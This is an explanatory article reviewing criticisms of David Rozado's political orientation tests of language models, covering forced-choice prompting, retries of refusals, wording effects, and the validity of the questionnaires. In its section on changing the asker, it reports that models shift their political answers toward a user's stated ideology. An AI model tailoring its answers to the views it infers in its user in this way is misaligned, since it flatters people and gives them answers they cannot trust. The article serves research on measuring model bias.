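# Methodological criticisms of David Rozado's political orientation tests of large language models

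## How Rozado tests the politics of language models

David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, studies political bias in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He gives the models political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that turn answers to political statements into a position on one or more scales, such as left to right. Most chatbots score left of centre. Researchers generally accept that the models get these scores, but disagree about how much a questionnaire for humans can reveal about a language model and whether the same model would get the same score if the experimenter asked differently.

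### From a blog post to PLOS ONE

Rozado published his first post on this work in his Substack newsletter on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. UnHerd (2022), a British opinion website, reported on it two days later. On 13 December, he wrote in the American magazine Reason that four popular quizzes had all placed ChatGPT's answers on the left (*Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, 2022).

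Rozado (2023), in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, widened the set to 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish. He gave the tests by hand and often added "please choose one of the following" before the list of answers, to push ChatGPT to take a stance. Fourteen tests placed its answers on the left and one, the Nolan Test, placed them in the centre. The 14 include a Pew Research Center typology quiz. The then-current version of ChatGPT (9 January 2023) had refused to answer some of the quiz's questions, so Rozado used answers from the 15 December 2022 version, which had answered them all. He reports the substitution, but the total of 14 doesn't reflect the refusals.

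Rozado acknowledged in the paper that political orientation is hard to define and that the tests may not measure it reliably or consistently. He also wrote that OpenAI's usage limits kept him from repeating each test often enough to estimate how much the scores varied. Scores on two of the four tests he was then using shifted towards the centre between the first version of ChatGPT and the version of 15 December. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, which re-ran several of the tests in October 2023, found a weaker lean overall than Rozado had reported. One test put ChatGPT 2.8% to the right of neutral, though the Political Compass Test still gave a fairly clear left-libertarian score.

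Once developers could query the models with code, repeating the tests became easy, and Rozado ran a much larger study. He posted the preprint on 2 February 2024 and revised it on 2 June, and PLOS ONE published it on 31 July. Between the two versions, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) criticised the whole approach, so the published text includes a reply.

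### The Political Compass Test

Both of Rozado's papers use the Political Compass Test, and so do most of his critics. The political journalist Wayne Brittenden launched it as a website in 2000. It has 62 one-sentence statements, such as "All authority should be questioned". Röttger and colleagues count 7 on one's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. The respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so a person with no view still has to agree or disagree.

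A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, each between −10 and 10. The economic axis runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social axis runs from libertarian (negative), meaning in favour of personal freedom, to authoritarian (positive). *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) assigns 43 of the 62 statements to the social axis and 18 to the economic axis, leaving one unaccounted for.

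### The 2024 procedure

The larger study, *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), used 11 tests with 401 items in total. Rozado chose the tests by their rank in Google's search results and, for the Nolan and Eysenck tests, by their academic background. He used several because critics can fault any single test as a measure of political orientation, and a result that holds across many tests is harder to attribute to the flaws of one.

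Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, which had been further trained to follow instructions and talk with users. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok, along with open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen series. For comparison, he gave the same tests to five base models, which had been trained only to continue a text. He ran each test ten times on each model in December 2023 and January 2024, for a total of 2,640 tests of the conversational models (11 × 24 × 10).

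Rozado's script presents each statement, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on its own. It first clears the chat history, so the model sees none of the other 61 statements and none of its earlier answers. The script then draws a prefix and a suffix at random from sets of 18 and 28 neutral phrases, which allows 504 pairings, and sends the prefix, the statement, the four allowed answers and the suffix as a single message. The random draw is meant to keep any one phrasing from tilting all the answers in the same direction. One of the suffixes is "I select the answer:", which strongly pushes a system that continues text to choose an option, since the most likely next words are one of the four answers. Wording that tells the model to pick from the list is called a forced-choice prompt.

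A model might reply in a few sentences that unregulated markets can leave poor people with little real freedom, without using any of the four allowed answers word for word. Rozado therefore passes the reply to GPT-3.5, which classifies it as one of those answers, a step called stance detection. GPT-3.5 would probably classify this reply as "disagree", but it also has to distinguish that from "strongly disagree".

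If the model instead replies that, as an AI, it has no political opinions, GPT-3.5 marks the reply as invalid, as it does with incoherent text. The script then tries the item again, up to ten times. If every attempt fails, the script leaves the item blank. But three of the 11 tests give no result when an answer is missing, so for those the script picks an allowed answer at random. The recorded answer is scored with the other 61 by the test's own method. The model's position is the average of the pairs of coordinates from ten runs.

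Two links in this chain can introduce error, and Rozado gives figures for both. He compared GPT-3.5's classifications with his own reading of 119 replies from conversational models and found 93% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For base models, on 110 replies, agreement fell to 56% and kappa to 0.41, because those models so often produced text that made no sense. The check on the conversational models is reassuring as far as it goes. But it rests on one human rater and about five replies per model, which is too few to show whether the errors on any particular test lean to one side.

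The random answers have very little effect on the scores. The script used them for 105 of 96,240 items, about 0.1%, and random answers pull a score towards the centre. The retries matter more, because about 11% of the conversational models' replies were invalid, and a model that declines several times before picking an option gets the same score as one that picks it at once.

### The results and Rozado's reading of them

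On the Political Compass Test, the 24 conversational models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, a moderately left-wing and libertarian position. The standard deviations across models were 1.74 and 1.63, so both means lie more than two standard deviations from zero. The three other tests that Rozado plots on two axes gave similar results, with one exception. The tests use different units, so only the direction of their scores can be compared.

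| Test | Axis (negative end first) | Mean | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | left to right | −3.69 | −4.39 to −3.00 |
| Political Compass Test | libertarian to authoritarian | −4.19 | −4.84 to −3.54 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | left to right | −3.19 | −3.82 to −2.56 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | authoritarian versus libertarian | no significant lean | |
| Political Coordinates Test | left to right | −11.43 | −15.70 to −7.15 |
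| Political Coordinates Test | libertarian to communitarian | −22.47 | −28.69 to −16.25 |
| Eysenck Political Test | social democrat to conservative | −11.68 | −14.57 to −8.78 |
| Eysenck Political Test | tough-minded to tender-minded | 35.61 | 27.98 to 43.24 |

(The journal text has 3.61 for the last mean, which falls outside its own interval. The revised preprint by Rozado has 35.61.)

On six of the remaining seven tests, the models leaned the same way. On the American edition of the iSideWith quiz, which measures agreement with political parties, they sided more with the Democrats and the Greens than with the Republicans and the Libertarians. On the British edition, they sided more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. The Nolan Test was again the exception, with most models in the centre. Scores were fairly stable between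 runs, with a median variation of about 8%.

These significance tests treat the 24 models as independent, but they may not be. Rozado notes that other developers may have trained their models on text from ChatGPT, in which case some of the agreement between models would come from that shared source. He doubts that this could explain the results for every model in the sample.

The models in the study are now several generations old, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models three questionnaires, and 96.3% of the placements fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues collected more than 260 million model responses to the Political Compass Test. They justify using a fixed-answer questionnaire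 partly by the consistent direction of the lean that Rozado had found.

Rozado writes that his results are not evidence that companies deliberately put political preferences into their models. The lean could be an unintended by-product of the instructions that companies give to the people who rate model answers, or of prevailing cultural norms that a model extends to political questions. He also cannot tell at which stage of training the lean arises. The base models scored close to the centre, which might suggest that it comes later, but their answers were so often incoherent that he calls this part of the study inconclusive. He showed that later training on a modest amount of partisan text can move a model's score to the left or the right, but this does not establish whether later training caused the lean in the commercial chatbots.

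Critics make four objections to the measurement itself. A model's answers may be unstable, so a small change in the prompt's wording changes the score. The retry rule discards refusals, although declining to take sides may be the model's normal behaviour. The questionnaires, most of them free web quizzes, may measure even people's politics poorly. Finally, hardly anyone gives a chatbot a list of options and tells it to choose, a point Rozado later made himself in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025).

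## Experiments that change the prompt, the pressure to answer or the asker

Before running their own experiments, Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies, including Rozado's, that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten used a forced-choice prompt. Only three had checked whether altering the test, rather than just repeating the same prompt, changed the scores. In one of these, Jochen Hartmann and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 five altered versions of the test. The model stayed left-libertarian on all five but scored much closer to the centre when the statements were negated.

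Röttger and colleagues tested up to ten models in January 2024, including two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of Mistral 7B. The effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### The pressure to pick an answer

They first showed each model a statement and the four allowed answers, with no instruction to choose one. Zephyr, a small open model built on Mistral, and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and the fourth GPT version gave one valid answer. Even the two Mistral models, which complied most often, gave invalid responses to about a quarter of the statements.

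Most of the invalid responses, which the test cannot score, discussed the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers read 100 of them, spread evenly over the ten models, and 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion. But 63 went on to give arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only 6 refused to answer.

Röttger and colleagues next added instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 versions still gave almost no valid answers, whereas at least 80.6% of the GPT-3.5 versions' responses were valid. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt included a threat. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only under pressure, we learn little about it from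 the side it picks.

Rozado accepts much of this. In the PLOS ONE paper he calls the objection to forced choice "more valid" than the objection about unstable answers, and recommends that future studies look at long, open-ended replies. He also repeated his experiments without the suffix that asks for an answer. The conversational models' scores hardly changed, though their average rate of invalid responses rose from 11% to 20%. This is some evidence that the suffix doesn't create the lean, but the prompts still included the list of answers, and he also changed the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

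Rozado has kept using the tests since then, as one method among several. In a later update he gave four of the tests to newer models and again found most of the models left of centre, with Grok-3 closer to the middle.

### What the retries select for

The rate of invalid responses averaged 11% but varied widely between models. For some it was below 1%, while for GPT-4 it was 33% and for Claude Instant 31%, mostly because they said that they had no political preferences. Because of the retries, Rozado's scores reflect only the replies in which a model took a side.

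Suppose a model declines to judge a statement 90% of the time, disagrees with it 7% of the time and agrees 3% of the time. A test that asks up to ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting an answer, and 70% of those answers will be "disagree". The test then records a fairly clear opinion on a statement the model nearly always declines to judge.

The invalid rate also doesn't show how many statements a model normally declines, because every failed attempt adds another reply to the count. If a model always declines 5 statements out of 100 and answers the other 95 on the first try, the script collects 50 invalid replies out of 145, or 34%. A model that declines every statement a third of the time would have almost the same rate.

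GPT-4 gave valid answers two-thirds of the time in one study and almost never in the other. The studies used different prompts and settings, and they also defined a valid answer differently. Röttger and colleagues used a program that looked for the label of one of the four options. Rozado used GPT-3.5 as a classifier, and it could well have counted an argument for one side as "agree" or "disagree".

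Retries probably matter less for recent models. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that political refusals were rare throughout its experiments. But *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found substantial differences between models in how often they gave a usable response.

### Rewording the question

Röttger and colleagues measured paraphrase robustness, the degree to which answers stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. They wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each statement and kept everything else the same, including the warning about the user's job. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that had given the most valid answers.

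GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. The distance between these two results is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements depending on the prompt wording, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten prompt wordings.

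Rozado replies that the comparison with a spinning arrow is questionable because his results point in a similar direction across runs, models and tests. He adds that scores varied little between runs, with a median coefficient of variation of 8.03%, even though his script changed the phrases around each statement.

The two findings are compatible. Rozado's script changes the phrasing with every statement, so the effects of different phrasings largely cancel out within a single run. Röttger and colleagues keep one phrasing for the whole test, so if it pushes many answers the same way, the effects add up.

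An invented test shows how much this matters. It has 62 answers, each scored −1 (left) or +1 (right), and the final score is their average. Thirty-nine answers stay the same under every phrasing and add up to −25. The other 23 depend on the phrasing and are equally likely to be left or right.

If the script draws a phrasing separately for each statement, the 23 answers vary independently. The expected score is −25/62, or −0.40, with a standard deviation of √23/62, or 0.08. If one phrasing applies to the whole test and moves all 23 answers together, the score can be as low as −48/62 (−0.77) or as high as −2/62 (−0.03). More generally, if each pair of unstable answers has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

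σ = √(23 × (1 + 22ρ)) / 62

which rises from 0.08 when ρ is 0 to 0.37 when ρ is 1. The average is −0.40 in every case, and the model has the same 23 unstable answers.

So small differences between Rozado's runs don't show that phrasing has little effect, because his procedure would produce them even if a third of the answers depended on phrasing. To answer the objection, he would have to compare scores between phrasings instead of between runs. His procedure is still a sensible way to estimate a model's average position over many phrasings, and for the models he tested that average was usually on the left.

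The temperature setting may also have made the wording effects look larger. Röttger and colleagues set it to zero, so the model always gave its most probable answer. If a new wording lowers the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49%, every answer changes at temperature zero. Rozado used 0.7 where he could set the temperature, and at that setting the same shift would change only a few answers in a hundred. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns that deterministic settings can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to the prompt.

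The median of 8.03% is hard to interpret. Rozado divided the standard deviation of a model's scores on a test by their mean, so the result depends on where the scale puts its zero. A standard deviation of 0.3 is 8% of a mean of −3.7 but 30% of a mean of −1, although both scores are equally stable. His tests mix scales centred on zero with scales centred on 50, where the same spread gives a much smaller percentage for a score near the centre. Rozado also doesn't say in the paper how he handled negative means, which make the ratio negative. If he kept the minus signs, the median understates the variation. Reporting standard deviations in each test's own units would avoid both problems.

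### Wording effects in newer models

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three questionnaires to seven newer models, using ten opening questions derived from Röttger and colleagues' experiment. They calculated how much of the variation in scores went with the model and how much with the wording. The measure is eta squared:

η² = SS(factor) / SS(total)

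where SS is a sum of squared differences from the mean. On the five scales in their main table, the model accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation and the wording for less than 2%. On a sixth, the authority scale of a questionnaire called SapplyValues, which appears only in the appendix, the model's share was 73%.

The tiny share for wording is less conclusive than it looks, because opposite effects on different models largely cancel out in this kind of analysis. In the older experiment, for example, the word "perceive" went with a further-left economic score for Mistral and a more central one for GPT-3.5.

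Across the ten wordings, the standard deviations for individual models ran from 0.12 to 0.40 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test and from 0.14 to 0.34 on the social axis. These are far too small for swings like GPT-3.5's to be common. Gemini 2.5 Flash's economic scores varied less across ten wordings (0.23) than across ten runs with identical wording (0.72), so any effect of wording is hard to distinguish from chance.

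The study is good evidence that small rewordings now matter less, at least when the rest of the prompt is strict. Every prompt described the task as a standardised survey for academic research, required exactly one answer and banned explanations. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the pressure to answer changes.

Other studies find that the prompt does affect scores. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues report in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that generation settings barely change the scores but that the phrasing of the prompt can change them significantly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that the language of the test, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers each added significant variation to most models' economic scores, with language among the largest influences. A statistically significant effect can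 be small, so these results are compatible with the small standard deviations, but they make a single run with one prompt a poor basis for comparing two models with similar scores.

### Free text and the order of the answers

Röttger and colleagues also removed the list of answers. They told GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write about each statement, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human readers' labels in at least 99% of the cases checked.

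GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. Most changes on economic statements moved the answer to the right, and most changes on social statements moved it in a libertarian direction.

A general tendency to disagree more in free text could explain both movements. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, sorted the test's statements by whether agreeing is the left-wing or the right-wing answer. On the social axis, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 25 statements and the left-wing answer to 10, so switching to "disagree" usually makes a model look more libertarian. The economic statements are almost evenly split, but a model that leans left will have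 agreed mostly with the left-wing ones, and switching those answers moves it to the right. The change may therefore reflect the format more than politics. Even so, about a third of the statements received opposite answers in the questionnaire and in free text.

Models can also prefer an option because of its label, such as "Option A", or its place in the list. Rozado replies that his 11 tests presumably list their answers in different orders, and that random answers give scores near the centre. But a steady preference for one option is not random, and it could push a score to one side.

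A habit of agreeing or disagreeing with every statement doesn't seem to explain the leftward lean, at least on the Political Compass Test. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements on which agreeing is right-wing and 20 on which it is left-wing. On their scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), a model that always chose "agree" would score (36 − 20)/62, or +0.26, and one that always chose "strongly disagree" would score −0.52. Five of their six models scored below −1, further left than either habit would put them.

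### Changing the asker

Rozado's prompts include no information about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether such information changes the answers by keeping the questions fixed and adding one sentence about the asker. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, the Pew typology quiz and Pew's American Trends Panel, a long-running survey with published answers from Democrats and Republicans.

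For the Pew panel questions, they used the Wasserstein distance to compare each model's answer with those of the two parties' supporters. This distance measures how far answers would have to move along the response scale to turn one distribution into the other. When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The table gives the results for the 500 panel questions that divide the parties most. Its last column comes from a follow-up on 30 of these questions, in which the models first had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear.

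| Sentence about the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

A conservative Republican asker lowered the share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed to the right of the midpoint. A progressive asker raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. *Framing the Narrative* supports the main result. Across ten models, the user's stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

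Törnberg and Schimmel interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to match its answers to the user's apparent views. They argue that models already take a questionnaire with no stated asker to come from an academic who expects progressive answers, so saying the asker is progressive changes little. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar.

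The asymmetry is weak evidence for this account because the models started so close to the left end of the scale. From 70–77%, the share could rise by at most 23 to 30 points but could fall by 70 or more. The progressive shift looks much larger as a proportion of the available room. The authors also report that the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one in Wasserstein distance (0.081 against 0.010), but this ratio is unreliable because its denominator is so close to zero.

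They also found that models further to the left by default moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with a fixed ideology should resist the conservative cue. But a model that starts further left has more room to move right, and they accept that limits at the ends of the scale would also produce this correlation. With only six models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. Their test of the asymmetry gives p = 0.031, the smallest value possible with six models, which means that all six showed the same pattern.

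The models may also have treated the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" as an instruction to give a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel think this almost certainly explains part of the effect. A less ambiguous version introduced the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and produced a smaller shift in the same direction. The models therefore probably adapt to the asker to some degree.

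It's less clear that the models lean left by default because they are adapting to an imagined progressive academic. When the researchers asked them to rate the likely asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4. The models may have named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted because they would have given that answer anyway.

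The researchers also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree with a postal survey. On the 30 most divisive questions, these introductions changed the average distance from Democrats' answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican introduction. If the lean came mainly from the models inferring that an academic was asking, the retiree introduction should have reduced it much more. But the retiree and ordinary American introductions still mentioned a survey, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would answer the same questions in everyday conversation.

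## Whether the questionnaires measure political orientation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Poor questions could make a model's score a poor guide to its politics, even if the model gave the same answers however the prompt was worded and whoever asked.

When the test-takers are people, researchers can check a political test against outside information, such as party identification. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built a 12-question party scale from its 2012 survey of political values. It chose questions whose answers correlated with party identification, and gave the most weight to those with the strongest correlation among voters. It set the centre of the scale at the average registered voter's score. A score to the right of centre therefore means that the person answers more like a Republican than the average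 registered voter does.

A language model has no party membership or voting record to compare with its questionnaire score, so evidence that the questionnaires measure political orientation has to be indirect. Different tests could give similar results, the score could change after the model is trained on partisan text, or the score could predict what the model writes in ordinary use.

### The case against the instruments

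The makers of the Political Compass Test have published little about how they developed its statements or whether they tested them beforehand. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, conclude that the test is not a scientific instrument. They also object to loaded statements, which push the respondent towards an answer, and to irrelevant ones such as "Astrology accurately explains many things."

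Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, points out that links between political views and seemingly unrelated beliefs come from human societies and may not exist in a model. If people who believe in astrology tend to vote differently from everyone else, a question about astrology gives a weak clue to a person's politics. But a model might reject astrology only because its training text contains many debunkings, and its answer would still change its political score.

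He makes the same objection to the whole social axis, which combines nationalism, religiousness, social conservatism and militarism. These may occur together in many Americans, but nobody has shown that they do in language models. An experiment in *Navigating the digital spectrum* suggests that the problem is real. Eight models were instructed to answer as left-wing authoritarians. Among the seven larger models, 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, as requested, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, about what chance would give. One model, explaining its answer in this role, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The test scores that answer as libertarian, though a left-wing authoritarian could easily give it. The paper doesn't establish whether the models or the questionnaire caused the failure.

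The compass also has no equivalent of Pew's average voter. Its scoring rules set the zero point, while the public's average position differs between countries and changes over time. A score left of centre therefore doesn't necessarily mean left of the public.

Rozado's other tests vary in quality. He chose tests mainly by their high rank in Google's results, which indicates popularity rather than accuracy. Four of the 11, including the Eysenck test, come from one website, IDRlabs. IDRlabs defends its Political Coordinates Test as neutrally worded and "designed with input from all major political groups", in an article that also appeared as CelebrityTypes' *why we made the political coordinates test* (2016). This is the publisher's own account, and it doesn't establish that the test is valid. Another of the 11, the World's Smallest Political Quiz, comes from an advocacy group, the Advocates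 for Self-Government. A blog post also titled *World's Smallest Political Quiz* calls the quiz "a persuasive tool, not a measurement instrument".

Such questionnaires can fail with people too. In a doctoral thesis on voting advice applications, which match users with parties, Bruinsma found most of the scales inadequate because users often took shortcuts and did not always understand the questions.

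Pew Research Center's typology quiz is probably the best documented of Rozado's tests. The current version, *Where do you fit in the political typology?*, compares each respondent with a representative survey of more than 10,000 American adults. Rozado used an earlier version, which also placed most of the models left of centre. This makes it harder to attribute the lean to amateur questionnaires alone.

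### Whether many tests make up for the flaws of one

Rozado answers criticism of any single test by pointing out that he used 11. This is a good reply if the tests make different mistakes. Ten of the 11 placed the models on the left. If the models had no lean and each test were equally likely to err to the left or the right, ten or more would do so only about 0.6% of the time (12/2,048). But the 11 tests come from only seven publishers, and tests from the same publisher may share flaws. Counting each publisher once gives six out of seven on the left, and six or more would land there by chance about 6% of the time (8/128). If all the tests share a flaw, their agreement is even weaker evidence that the models lean left.

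The questionnaires share one flaw, a fixed list of answers. In *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* (2014), Pew Research Center responds to quiz-takers frustrated at having to choose between two extremes. A model may also favour one end of an answer scale regardless of the question, and that tendency would carry over from test to test.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this habit in 56 models. Their personality questionnaire included pairs of opposites such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". They describe each answer x, leaving out random error, as

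x = m + k(θ − m) + b

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the response bias, and k is +1 or −1 depending on which way the statement points. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both kinds of statement, the trait estimate is exactly at the midpoint of 3 and the bias is +1. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. More capable models had less of it, but still more than the average person.

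The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, not politics. It also explains differences between models, whereas Rozado's main result is a lean that most models share. Some models were biased towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so much of the bias would cancel out in an average of 24 models. Response bias is therefore a better reason to distrust a ranking of the models than to distrust their shared lean.

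Tests can give results in the same direction but differ in the details. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared models' scores in Spanish and English on both the compass and the Political Coordinates Test from IDRlabs. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored clearly further left on economics in Spanish on the IDRlabs test, but only Mistral Large did so on the compass.

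### A comparison with the World Values Survey

Faulborn and colleagues compared the compass with the better-documented joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They combined the compass's statements with political items from that questionnaire and put the resulting 89 statements to 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama, Mistral and Falcon.

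They used GPT-4 to write two more versions of each statement, one reworded and one politically reversed. They then presented all three versions in ten ways, such as asking for an opinion or giving the bare statement. They ran each of the 30 resulting prompts per statement three times, collecting 88,110 responses in total. Nine of the ten prompts let the model answer in its own words, and a classifier sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. They dropped about a third of the data because the classifier's confidence was too low.

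Their measure starts with the share of left-wing statements a model agrees with, minus the share it disagrees with. It does the same for right-wing statements, then takes half the difference:

B(side) = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

Bias = (B(right) − B(left)) / 2

A, D and N are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers to that side's statements. The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, B(left) is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, B(right) is −0.3, and its bias is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so the formula removes the simplest kind of response bias.

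The compass gave GPT-3.5 a considerably stronger left-wing lean than the World Values Survey items did. It also exaggerated the cultural lean of both Mistral models and one Llama model. The two questionnaires ranked the 11 models similarly but not identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. If there were no ties, this means they put 44 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order on cultural issues and 47 on economic ones.

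Bernardelle and colleagues make the usual practical case for the compass. They accept that fixed answers lose much of a model's reasoning, but keep the test because it gives a consistent basis for large-scale comparison. The compass is consistent, but the case for it is weaker because a different questionnaire would reverse the order of roughly one pair of models in six.

The left lean that Rozado found also appeared with a different questionnaire, but its size depends on the questions. Conversational models were further left than their base versions in all three open model families. No model was clearly on the right, and GPT-4 was close to the centre.

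Calling the compass result an exaggeration assumes that the World Values Survey results are accurate. The survey is the better instrument for people, but nobody has validated it for language models either, and Pikuliak's doubts about human patterns of opinion also apply to it.

Faulborn and colleagues illustrate the effect of framing with two statements about welfare. The compass statement is that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support". The World Values Survey statement is "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for." GPT-3.5 agreed with both, which counts as a right-wing answer to the first and a left-wing answer to the second. But the answers don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can want a generous state that excludes people who turn down work. The compass also makes GPT-3.5 look more right-wing in this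 example, which is the opposite of the compass's overall effect.

### How few answers it takes to move a score

The compass website does not publish the weights it uses to score answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* worked them out from the scores the site returned for 372 random sets of answers. Weights fitted to 322 of the sets predicted the scores for the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. The one statement missing from the split between the axes, about stopping "predator multinationals" from creating monopolies, has no effect on either score.

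The economic axis has only 18 statements, compared with 43 on the social axis, so each one carries more weight. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the score by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the change of wording moved GPT-3.5's economic score by 1.7 points, which is equivalent to about one and a half fully reversed answers (1.7 / 1.11). If the four options are evenly spaced, that equals four or five switches between "agree" and "disagree".

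*Language Non-Invariance* found shifts of a similar size in newer models. The researchers reworded the English statements by machine-translating them into German and back. Four of the five models then scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further right on economics, about the effect of reversing one or two answers. All four stayed left of centre. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so the rewording may not explain the whole shift. A gap of a point or two between two models on this axis may reflect different answers to only a couple of questions.

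Pikuliak worries that with so few questions even random answers can look like an ideology. He simulated 1,000 random respondents, and their scores varied widely. With the reconstructed weights, random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so a single economic score of −3.7 would not be very surprising. Rozado averaged ten runs, which reduces the economic standard deviation to about 0.6 (2.0 / √10). A model with his average score of −3.69 is then almost six standard deviations from the centre, so random answering is not a plausible explanation. However, all ten runs use the same 18 economic statements, so averaging them doesn't increase the number of questions.

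### The evidence in Rozado's own results

The Nolan Test results are hard to reconcile with the claim that all the tests measure the same thing. Like the World's Smallest Political Quiz, the Nolan Test gives separate scores for economic and personal issues, with 50 as the neutral point. On the World's Smallest Political Quiz, the 24 conversational models averaged 33 on economic issues and 71 on personal ones, which put most of them in its progressive region. On the Nolan Test, their economic scores did not differ significantly from 50, and their personal scores averaged 57, a much smaller lean in the same direction. Either the Nolan Test understates the models' lean or other tests exaggerate it. Rozado writes that the disparity calls for further investigation of the tests' validity and reliability.

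A central score is hard to interpret. Rozado points out that a respondent can get one by holding moderate views or by giving strong answers that cancel out. Picking every answer at random also produces a central score, and Rozado's base models scored about the same as an imaginary model that does this.

Individual answers can help separate these cases. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the smallest model scored near the centre, and its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was about 70% on both axes. The small model's central score therefore reflects the lack of a consistent response to the statements rather than moderation. Counting the Nolan Test answers the same way would help show what its central scores mean.

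Rozado's strongest evidence that the tests measure something political comes from three versions of GPT-3.5 that he trained himself. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 texts, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker and excerpts from books by Joseph Stiglitz. He trained RightWingGPT on 31,848 texts from sources such as National Review and the books of Thomas Sowell, and DepolarizingGPT on material by a think tank that tries to combine left-wing and right-wing views. The first two moved left and right on the tests as expected, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre. Rozado reports similar results across all 11 tests, so even the Nolan Test seems able to detect a strong lean.

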